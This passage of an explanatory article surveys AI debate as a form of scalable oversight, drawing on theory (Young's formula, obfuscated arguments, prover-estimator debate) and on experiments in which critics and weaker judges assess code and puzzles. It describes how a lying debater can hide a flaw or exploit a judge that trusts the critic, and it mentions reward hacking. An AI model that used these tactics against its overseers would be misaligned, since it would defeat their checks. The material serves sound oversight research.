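| Plays safe | Plays safe | 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.1 and 1.1 |

With either bonus, the second model does best by copying the first. The first model can predict this, so it compares the reward for both sharing with the reward for both playing safe. When the bonus is 0.2, the reward is 1 for sharing and 0.9 for playing safe, so the models pool their knowledge. When the bonus is 0.4, the reward for playing safe rises to 1.1, so they stop pooling and the score falls from 1 to 0.7. The models switch at a bonus of 0.3, the difference between *R* and *P*. If the first model shared, the second would betray it only if the bonus exceeded 0.8.

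The order of play matters. If both models chose at once, a model that shared while the other played safe would get 0.2, less than if it also played safe. Both playing safe would then be an equilibrium even without a bonus, although both sharing would be one too.

In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed, one debater's gain is always the other's loss. Young's game instead lets both models gain from a better output, and both can collect the bonus at the same time. The threshold of 0.3 therefore doesn't predict how a zero-sum debate would go, because the agents in such a debate have no common reward to protect and each will reveal only what helps it win.

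The original rules also discourage a debater from building on its opponent's ideas. In Irving and colleagues' holiday debate, Alice names Alaska and Bob names Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. They admit that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk, but they want to train debaters to open with the best answer they can find. If neither debater can find the best answer without the other, a debate under these rules may expose the weakness of both answers without producing a better one.

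Young also considers models that learn from each other during the debate. In each round, one model reveals a piece of private knowledge and the other learns it. If the models are honest, sharing four equally valuable pieces takes four rounds. If a model strategically reveals only half as much useful information as it could, Young's bound on the number of rounds doubles. If it reveals nothing useful, no number of rounds will help.

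### Pooling in experiments

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with cooperation between different models, pairing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The study used 620 questions from three expert-level sets, chosen because the two models in a pair disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its initial answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the final verdict.

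| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models, without any exchange | 57.0% |
| Cooperative exchange | 62.1% |

The debates did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. Even having the models argue separately worked better, which fits Young's concern that rivalry can prevent models from combining what they know. But the models followed instructions and received no training, so the experiment did not vary the reward for winning. It also included no pairs of identical models, so it cannot show whether different knowledge helped.

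The result is less encouraging by Young's measure of success, the advantage over the better model. The better model in each pair was right on 64.6% of these questions on average, slightly more than the judge achieved after the cooperative exchange. The judge did better than the better model with GLM and Kimi (67.6% to 64.9%), but worse with GPT-4o and Claude (56.5% to 64.4%). One of the two models always had the right answer, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The judge had little influence on the result. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judge models, accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so a wrong answer almost always passed if both models agreed on it.

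Models may fail to pool knowledge even when they have no reason to compete. Psychologists study this problem in people with *hidden-profile* tasks, which *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts to language models. Every agent receives some common facts, which point to a wrong option, and some private facts. The agents can identify the right option only by combining their private facts. A single agent can solve each task if it receives all the facts, so a group's failure comes from the discussion rather than from a lack of reasoning ability. Human groups tend to talk mostly about what everyone already knows, and *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models reproduce many of the same failures. The private knowledge in these tasks comes from the agents' instructions, whereas in Young's argument it comes from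 their training data. Knowledge from training might be harder to pool, because a model cannot necessarily identify which of its knowledge the other one lacks.

Using different models can also help without any debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that discussions among different small models did no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers from the same models.

### The perfect judge and the PSPACE result

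Young's conclusion about copies assumes that the judge always gives every output the score it deserves. This assumption explains why the conclusion seems to contradict the theorem that debate lets a limited judge decide every problem in PSPACE, even when the debaters are two copies.

Such a judge would score the bank's withdrawal function lower with the race condition than without it, and RLAIF would train the model to write the sound version, if the model was able to. A critic would have nothing to add. But the judge in the original example read the code and found nothing wrong, so it would score both versions equally, and RLAIF would not train the model to prefer the sound one. A copy of the author could point to the line that opens the account without locking it, and the judge could check that line. The bank would then get a better function, even though the value of this debate is 0 under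 Young's formula.

The PSPACE theorem is about this kind of help. It assumes a limited judge and two debaters with unlimited computing power, so neither debater can work out anything that the other cannot. Young instead assumes a perfect judge and limits what the debaters know. The two results address different questions, so both can be true.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge needs to read. Suppose Alice claims that a computation made up of simple logical steps gives the result 0. She writes down the outcome of every step. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, looks up the outcomes Alice gave for the step and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits for the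 step number and three for the outcomes, or 23 in all. The paper proves that for every problem efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. A copy of Alice could play Bob's part, as in the count of primes.

Young cites this work and says that such results "have practical bite only in the knowledge-divergent regime". That conclusion assumes a perfect judge. Young lists this assumption among the paper's limitations, but argues that a judge's errors are irrelevant when the debaters share all their knowledge, because debate and RLAIF would produce the same output anyway. This would be right if the judge made the same errors with a debate as without one, but the purpose of debate is to reduce those errors.

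Experiments with real judges suggest that debate between copies of the same model can reduce judges' errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know of, such as mirror life. Before reading a debate, 41.3% of the human judges chose the correct statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. If debate helped only by combining different knowledge, two copies should not have helped the human judges. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

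The experiment included no debates between different models, so it does not show that copies are better. The consultants were also assigned the answers they argued for, which probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. But there is also evidence from training, where Kenton and colleagues found that debate with one model in both roles reduced reward hacking compared with RLAIF.

Young's argument still holds in a narrower form. If neither copy knows the bankers' rule for calculating interest, neither will object to the wrong rule, and even a careful judge won't hear about the mistake. To catch this kind of mistake, the second debater has to know something the first doesn't.

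### What the angles leave out

Young's formula uses the private information value, but the paper's discussion often relies on the angles between the models instead. It suggests that debate is worth little when the angles are small, and that its advantage "grows without bound" as the angles approach 90°. Neither claim is true in general, as two calculations not in the paper show.

The claim about unlimited growth comes from a special case in which all the principal angles have the same size, *θ*, and *w* extends equally far in each model's directions. The private information value is then *K* tan(*θ*/2). Putting this into the formula for the advantage gives

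$$\Delta = K\left(\sec\frac{\theta}{2} - 1\right)$$

where the secant is 1 divided by the cosine. Principal angles cannot exceed 90°, so *θ*/2 cannot exceed 45°, and there the tangent is only 1.

| Angle between the models | Private information value | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.09*K* | 0.004*K* |
| 30° | 0.27*K* | 0.04*K* |
| 60° | 0.58*K* | 0.15*K* |
| 90° | *K* | 0.41*K* |

In this special case, the advantage is therefore at most about 41% of what the better model can do alone. The private information value also never becomes much larger than *K*, so the pattern in which the advantage nearly equals *η* does not occur. The advantage is limited in every other case too, because no score can be higher than 1, so a model that already scores 0.8 can gain at most 0.2.

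Similar models can still gain a lot from debate, even in two dimensions. Suppose two models' subspaces are lines only 2° apart, and the ideal output lies in the same plane. With that angle fixed, the gain depends on where the ideal output points. If it points along the middle of the narrow gap between the lines, each model scores 0.9998 alone, and debate adds almost nothing. If it is rotated 90° from there, it is nearly perpendicular to both lines, and each model alone scores just 0.017. Together the models span the whole plane and can score 1, so the advantage of debate is about 0.98.

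A debate would probably not achieve that 0.98 in practice. To reach the ideal output, the models would have to take about 29 times A's arrow and subtract about 29 times B's, and any small error in either arrow would grow by the same factor. Young's formula counts every combination as available, even one this sensitive to error. Still, the example shows that what two models could gain from a debate depends on whether they differ on something the task needs, as well as on how similar they are overall. If two models disagreed about medieval poetry but agreed on every fact about databases, their differences would be useless to the bank.

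### Limits of the model and ways to test it

Apart from the perfect judge, the most important assumption is that scores are linear, meaning an output's score depends only on how far it points in one preferred direction. Young acknowledges that real principles are not linear. A requirement to be helpful, harmless and honest sets several conditions, and some of them have thresholds, such as whether an output is harmful. Very different outputs can also be good for different reasons. Young defends linear scoring as a local approximation, because a smooth curve looks straight up close, and expects the dependence on the models' angles to hold beyond the linear case.

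The formula gives an upper limit on what debate could achieve, because it assumes that both debaters play optimally, and training may not get them there. It also assumes that what each model knows doesn't change during the debate. Young notes that an opponent's argument may lead a model to use knowledge it had not drawn on, or help it form a new association. Debate could then exceed the formula's limit. This might also happen with copies of the same model if they had read different documents or followed different lines of thought.

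Comparing two models is also difficult, because the angles are meaningful only if one map can represent both models' outputs in the same space. Models from different developers may divide text into different units and represent it in different numbers of dimensions, so researchers would first have to align them. Young warns that the angles might then partly reflect the method of alignment. The framework best suits models that share a base but were fine-tuned differently, for example on medical, legal or scientific texts.

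As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a reply to the paper or tested its claims directly. Young cites a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which reported that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that oversight works better with different models. But that study did not isolate the effect of training data or test the formula.

For a direct test, researchers could fine-tune one base model into a medical specialist and a legal specialist of similar general ability. The two specialists would debate questions that require both fields, and pairs of identical specialists would debate the same questions before the same judge. To measure the advantage Young defines, researchers would also have to compare the mixed pair with the better specialist working alone. Such a test could also check Young's prediction about how long debates stay useful. Fine-tuned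 versions of one base model should have only a few relevant pieces of private knowledge and exhaust them in a short debate, while models with different original training data should keep benefiting from more rounds.

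## The case that the critic's advantage over the judge matters most

The arguments for copies and for different models both depend on how the two debaters compare with each other, whereas Elasky and colleagues compare the critic with the judge. They argue that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, provided the judge checks its claims. Every critic in their experiments was a copy of the proposer.

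### Five pairings of debaters and judges

The table lists the pairings, with the percentage of tasks that each model solved by itself.

| Tasks | Proposer and critic | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) |

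The code tasks were 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then apply it to a new grid. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post on the same experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain that they care more about tasks such as judging research proposals, but nobody could have checked whether the judge's verdicts on those were right.

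The critic read the proposer's answer and reasoned about it before deciding whether to agree. The instructions described this as a collaborative review, and a critic that rejected a correct answer lost. The consultancy baseline was open, which makes it stronger than the assigned consultancy that debate beat on every task in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues.

### Scoring a judge with macro-F1

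Suppose the bank has 200 withdrawal functions and already knows that 120 are sound and 80 are faulty. It asks the judge and the critic to sort them separately, with these invented results:

| | Sound, accepted | Sound, rejected | Faulty, accepted | Faulty, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 110 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Critic | 110 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

An F1 score measures how well a model identifies one class, here either the sound functions or the faulty ones. If *h* is the number of functions in that class that the model labelled correctly, and *e* is the total number of errors it made, then

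$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + e}$$

The judge made 60 errors, so its F1 score is 220/280, or 0.79, on sound functions and 60/120, or 0.50, on faulty ones. The average of these two scores, called *macro-F1*, is 0.64. The critic made 30 errors and scores 0.88 on sound functions and 0.80 on faulty ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.84.

Elasky and colleagues chose this measure because judges tend to accept too much. A judge that accepted all 200 functions would be right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38, because it would never identify a faulty one.

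The measure is itself biased, as a commenter on the forum post pointed out. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random has about 0.40. Debate could therefore look better just because it makes judges accept fewer answers. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for Qwen3.5-122B and its 35B judge, random judges that accepted answers as often as the real one did would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. This effect therefore explains only about one point of a 14-point gain.

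### Three gains and two null results

The table gives macro-F1 in points out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals for the gains. "Judge alone" means the judge saw only the task and the answer, much as in RLAIF. The scores come from the June 2026 rewrite of *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Debater and judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
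| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

In the last two pairings, debate may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect, probably no larger than three to five points. The three gains are smaller in plain accuracy, at 7.6 points for Qwen, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus.

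Most of the improvement over consultancy came from fewer false positives, meaning wrong answers that the judge accepted. These fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all tasks with the larger Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus. The judges did not reject many more correct answers as a result. False positives are the more harmful error in training because they reward a model for bad work.

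In the Opus pairing, the judge alone wrongly rejected correct answers on 21.0% of tasks. Hearing the proposer's explanation reduced this to 2.5%, but it also made wrong answers more convincing, and false positives rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. Adding the critic removed most of that increase, and the judge still accepted nearly all the correct answers.

The judge's instructions, which were to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a concrete failure, inflated debate's gain over consultancy with the larger Qwen models. Elasky and colleagues found debates in which the judge invented a bug and overruled two debaters who had correctly agreed that the program worked. With a simpler prompt, the judge's score rose from 69.2 to 77.4 in consultancy, but only from 83.3 to 84.7 in debate. The gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate.

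### A critic that classifies better than the judge

Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, but that is not always enough to make a copy a useful critic. All five debaters had this advantage, solving 60% to 74% of tasks themselves and judging 76% to 91% of answers correctly, yet two of them did not help their judges.

The critic's lead over the judge separates the pairings better. Applying the F1 formula to the critics' published error rates gives these approximate scores:

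| Debater | Critic's macro-F1 | Lead over judge alone | Wrong answers the critic accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 86 | +19 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | +18 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 74 | +12 | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 73 | −6 | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 74 | +1 | 37% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic had a clear lead over the judge. The size of the lead does not predict the size of the gain very well, since Opus had the smallest of the three leads and the largest gain. The three successful debaters were also the most capable, so some other ability that comes with general capability could explain the gains.

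Elasky and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing only the judge. They took the same debates between two copies of Qwen3.5-122B and had a third copy judge them instead of Qwen3.5-35B. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score in debate hardly changed, but the stronger judge did much better without a critic, scoring 80.1 alone compared with 66.1 for the smaller one. With the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

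The smaller judge with a critic scored 83.3, more than the larger judge scored alone. This is the goal of scalable oversight, but a simpler explanation than skilful judging is that the judge followed the critic, which itself scored about 86. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without the judge.

### Checking claims or accepting testimony

A developer needs the judge when the critic may be wrong or dishonest, so the judge has to verify what the critic says. If it treats the critic's statement as testimony instead, it decides which speaker sounds more credible, or merely summarises what they said.

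In one contest problem, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, *s*. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected a total as too small only if *s* was below *n*, but the lowest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum, and the judge then tried three nodes and a total of three. The smallest total for a root with two nodes below it is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the judge could see that the program was wrong without solving the whole problem.

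The gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity. The critic identified 0 as an input for which a program gave the wrong output. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program handled 0 by a special rule. No such rule existed, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking.

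| Debater and judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

No human checked these labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for small labelling errors to explain. Still, the drop does not establish that poor checking caused the null result, because the gpt-oss critic was also a worse classifier than its judge. A judge that adopted all the critic's verdicts would have scored lower than it did alone. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

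The high rates in the successful pairings also warrant some caution. In those pairings, the judges' scores in debate stayed within three points of their critics' scores, as they would if the judges had mostly copied the critics. The recall of the Qwen3.5-122B critic's judge (the share of the cases it should have identified that it did) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, which would explain part of the fall. Still, the researchers concede in the revised post that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping". A judge can count as having verified the answer because it traced some code, even if it never tested the point the critic got wrong.

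Letting the judge check a few claims can make debate less reliable. In an informal experiment posted on a forum, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about three fictional worlds. The judge could not read the worlds' descriptions, but could query another model about whether the text supported a statement. A small judge sided with the liar in 18.6% of debates when allowed no queries and in 26.1% when allowed two. For a judge as large as the debaters, the figure rose from 1.9% to 9.4%.

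Sometimes the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the liar and took this as support for the liar's whole case. In other debates, the model that answered the judge's questions rejected an honest claim only because the text did not mention a detail. More checking eventually helped the large judge, which made no mistakes in 39 debates when it could ask up to 20 questions. The judge struggled partly because it could not read the source, whereas the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could inspect the whole answer.

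### How much the rebuttals add

In Elasky and colleagues' full debates, the two agents exchanged rebuttals after the critic's opening statement. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the successful pairings, where the judge reached the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time. With Qwen3-4B as judge, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, with no overall improvement.

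A developer who only wants verdicts on finished answers can therefore save money by asking for one criticism instead of a full debate. For the Opus pairing, each task cost an estimated $0.76 with only the critic's opening and $1.55 with the full debate. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, where agents could learn to use them better, but these experiments involved no training.

The lack of benefit may also be specific to tasks like these. A critic can refute a faulty program by naming one input on which it fails, which leaves little to discuss. In the count of primes, however, the judge could not check the false total until several rounds had narrowed the dispute to a single number.

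### Results that depend on the baseline and the answer key

The revised post adds three sets of mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy in two of the three new pairings, so it now helped in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. But consultancy was often worse than no argument at all:

| Mathematics | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
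| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

For gpt-oss, the critic offset the harm caused by the proposer's one-sided defence, but the judge would have done as well without hearing any arguments. Debate clearly improved on the judge alone only for the larger Qwen pairing, where the gain was 4.9 points, compared with 15.5 over consultancy. A developer who currently uses RLAIF would care more about the gain over the judge alone than about the gain over consultancy.

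In earlier experiments, which Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Both debaters could propose answers, and when both were wrong, judges tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible.

On BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's false positive rate from 30% for the judge alone to 90%, partly because of faulty answer keys. A later review by Elasky and colleagues found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten entries and the judge accepted them, but the test required nine, so the researchers counted the judge's reasonable verdict as an error. They chose CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2 for the later study because those benchmarks had more reliable answer keys.

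### A check before deployment

Since debate helps some judges and not others, Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic on a small set of answers that people have already marked. In the bank's example, the critic's macro-F1 is 84 and the judge's is 64, and this 20-point lead is a reason to continue.

The bank would then run short debates and read the transcripts. If the critic says that two simultaneous requests can overdraw an account, the judge should trace both requests through the code, not just repeat the critic's statement and give a verdict.

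The 30 functions that the critic misjudged are the most informative. If the judge follows the critic on all 200 functions, its score also rises to 84, but it catches none of the critic's mistakes. If it corrects the critic's verdicts on five wrongly rejected functions and ten wrongly accepted ones, and makes no new errors, its score rises to about 92. Only the second result would show that the judge can use the critic's evidence without depending on its verdict.

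Comparing macro-F1 scores can also lead the bank to reject a useful critic. Suppose another critic catches only 30 of the 80 faulty functions, the same number as the judge. If they are the same 30, the critic adds nothing, but if they are a different 30, a judge that checked every objection correctly could catch 60. The scores would be identical in both cases, so the bank should also compare which functions each model gets wrong. This is one way a critic with different training could help without being better overall.

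Such a check is hard to carry out for research proposals and other work that nobody can mark reliably. The bank could test its critic on simple functions and hope that the result holds for complex ones, but the critic's advantage over the judge on easy tasks may disappear on hard ones. The method also doesn't measure that advantage after training changes the critic.

### How the other two positions would read the results

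Supporters of copies can point out that a second instance of the proposer was enough to improve three weaker judges. The result does not show that copies are the best critics, because no experiment used a critic from another model. It also does not directly test the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which the agents have opposed rewards. One commenter on the forum post said the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that grades answers with extra structure around it. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the set-up was not adversarial and said they also wanted to test zero-sum debate.

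The favourable results are easier to explain because the critics did not have opposed rewards. They had no reason to mislead the judge, so the judge usually did well to copy them. A debater rewarded for winning might learn to exploit that trust. Irving and colleagues rely on an equally strong opponent to expose such attempts, whereas a collaborative critic's usefulness depends on its verdict being better than the judge's.

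The gains are consistent with Young's theorem, which assumes a perfect judge. In these experiments, judges working alone were wrong on 17% to 37% of answers, so a copy had errors to correct. Elasky and colleagues also left the proposer's answer unchanged and measured only how well the judge labelled it.

Someone who favours different models could point to the errors that both copies missed. The Opus critic accepted about half of its copy's wrong answers. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed such mistakes, they found that critics had usually adopted the proposer's rule or framing of the problem instead of testing it against the task. A model with different training might have started from another rule. But the critics had read the proposer's answer before forming their own opinion, which could influence any model. Without a different critic for comparison, nobody can tell how much the shared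 weights mattered.

The same problem applies to the judges, because each came from the same model family as its debaters. Another commenter suggested that models from one family might understand each other's arguments better but also miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought the second effect was more likely and planned tests across families, though the revised post reports none. Such tests would have to separate the effect of changing the critic from the effect of changing the judge, since a judge may also favour text from its own family.

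## What happens when one debater is stronger

Two models from different developers are rarely equally good at a task or equally persuasive, so replacing one of two copies with a different model usually makes the debate uneven. Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to be evenly matched so that neither could win with a lie the other couldn't refute. Anthropic's 2023 progress update reported that judges did worse when the debaters' ratings differed. Theorists have since worked out how much weaker an honest debater can be and still win, and found that equal strength does not always protect the judge.

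### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can see that the number is not prime by using a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test. But the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. One of the factors must be smaller than the number's square root, so Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. He has to pick a range, and Alice divides that range into ten again. If he picks at random each time, his range will still contain the factor after six rounds in only one debate in a million, and the full search takes about 300 rounds.

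Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates it with a similar example. When Alice and Bob debated the number of primes up to 16, Bob could count each half of the range himself, but here making him a copy of Alice would not help, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Alice doesn't need to be cleverer than Bob if she can move the dispute to claims that neither of them can check.

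A judge could settle this dispute by running the Miller–Rabin test, but the example represents questions where the debaters have good reason to think an argument is false but cannot show the judge where it fails. According to the paper, obfuscated arguments also emerged naturally in Barnes's earlier experiments.

### Honest work against unlimited computing power

The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the honest one may need it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* limits the honest debater's computation but not the liar's. It applies to questions that someone could answer by following a written procedure of *T* steps, some of which require human judgement. In the simplest version, Alice writes down the result of every step and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes, as in the debate about a million-step computation. To find a false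 step, Bob carries out the procedure himself and looks for the first step where his result differs from Alice's.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, because following the procedure correctly would have led to the right answer. However long Alice spends deciding where to hide the mistake, Bob can find it by doing the procedure once. If Bob is the liar, Alice is safe as long as she followed the procedure, since any step he names will pass the check. In both cases, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than the length of the procedure.

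The paper's main example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The procedure requires Alice to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Because people may disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, Alice has to estimate what share of people would see one. Suppose she excludes a study and estimates that three quarters would. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters about that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

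This version also prevents Alice from rigging a simulation that involves chance. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. Under the judge's rules, the two numbers are added and any whole part is dropped, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result decides what happens next in the simulation. If either number is truly random, the result is too, so Alice can't choose events that suit her.

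The number of human ratings needed depends on how strongly small errors in the judgements affect the final answer, not on the length of the procedure. The paper measures this sensitivity with a constant *K*. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* points. The guarantee is theoretical, and the protocol is impractical as published. Even when *K* is 1, its constants require more than eight million ratings of the disputed step.

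The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because Alice has to write out every step. She cannot claim that a range contains no factors without showing the division for each number in it, and for a 600-digit number she would never finish. But honest debaters have to do the same. For the bank's withdrawal function, the author would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

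The theorem also assumes that the honest debater can predict human judgements very accurately. The liar can have any advantage in computing power, but the honest debater must still meet this minimum standard. A weaker model that cannot recognise a badly designed study would not meet it, however long it worked. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the need to match debaters by studying protocols with no opponent, in which a single agent proves to the judge that it carried out this kind of computation correctly.

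### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate* tries to keep the short debates of the 2018 game without its weakness to obfuscated arguments. Bob no longer has to find the false claim. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, states her answer. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer to the question is yes.
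2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and breaks her claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference, and if it differs in the opposite direction, she loses by the same rule.
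4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise from round to round. In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice could expect to gain only if she knew that 10% was too high or too low for a particular range. She doesn't know where the factor is, so her gains and losses would roughly cancel out over many debates. In this game, a flaw that neither debater can find helps Bob, whereas it helped the liar in the 2018 game.

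*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that, whatever Alice's strategy, Bob has a strategy that prevents her from gaining much by lying. But Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's. The bound on that computation includes the factor *q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 128 with two claims per round and about 11 billion with ten, so the method is practical only if Alice divides her argument into a few pieces at a time.

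The proof constructs Bob by using Alice's strategy many times, so he resembles a copy of Alice with extra computing time more than a different, weaker model. Developers cannot follow this construction because it requires the true answers. They would have to find Bob through training instead.

To win, an honest Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and her argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims cannot change the conclusion much. If the chance of error in each claim is at most *ε*, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρε*, where a lower *ρ* (rho) means a more stable argument.

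Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this majority, and *ρ* is 4 by the paper's calculation. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps to hold has a *ρ* of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make the whole proof fail. Bob could defeat even a correct proof of this kind by expressing a little doubt about every step. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it provides no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Stability therefore affects how many true answers Alice can defend, but Bob does not need it to defeat false ones.

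Stable arguments can still give a weak training signal. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of times she breaks down a claim. If *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 5, this minimum is 1/4,096, while the largest reward for a single round is 1. The current theorem comes from a July 2026 revision that corrected an error in the original definition of stability. The paper leaves experiments with language models to future work.

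### Ratings in the experiments of 2024

The theorems measure strength in steps of computation, but one language model may also be stronger because a judge finds its arguments more persuasive. Two studies from 2024 measured persuasiveness directly. Their figures are mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models tested, but their designs still show what self-play and cross-play can measure.

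Khan and colleagues used debates about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and quotes. A program checked the quotes against the text. The researchers compared debate with other protocols by having copies of one model debate each other, and compared debaters by matching different ones in a tournament.

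When two copies of a model debate, the judge's accuracy equals the win rate of the copy defending the correct answer. With GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters and the judge, and each argument chosen from 16 attempts, that copy won 76% of the time. Human judges sided with the correct copy in 88% of debates. Without arguments, the model judge was right on 48% of questions and the human judges on 60%.

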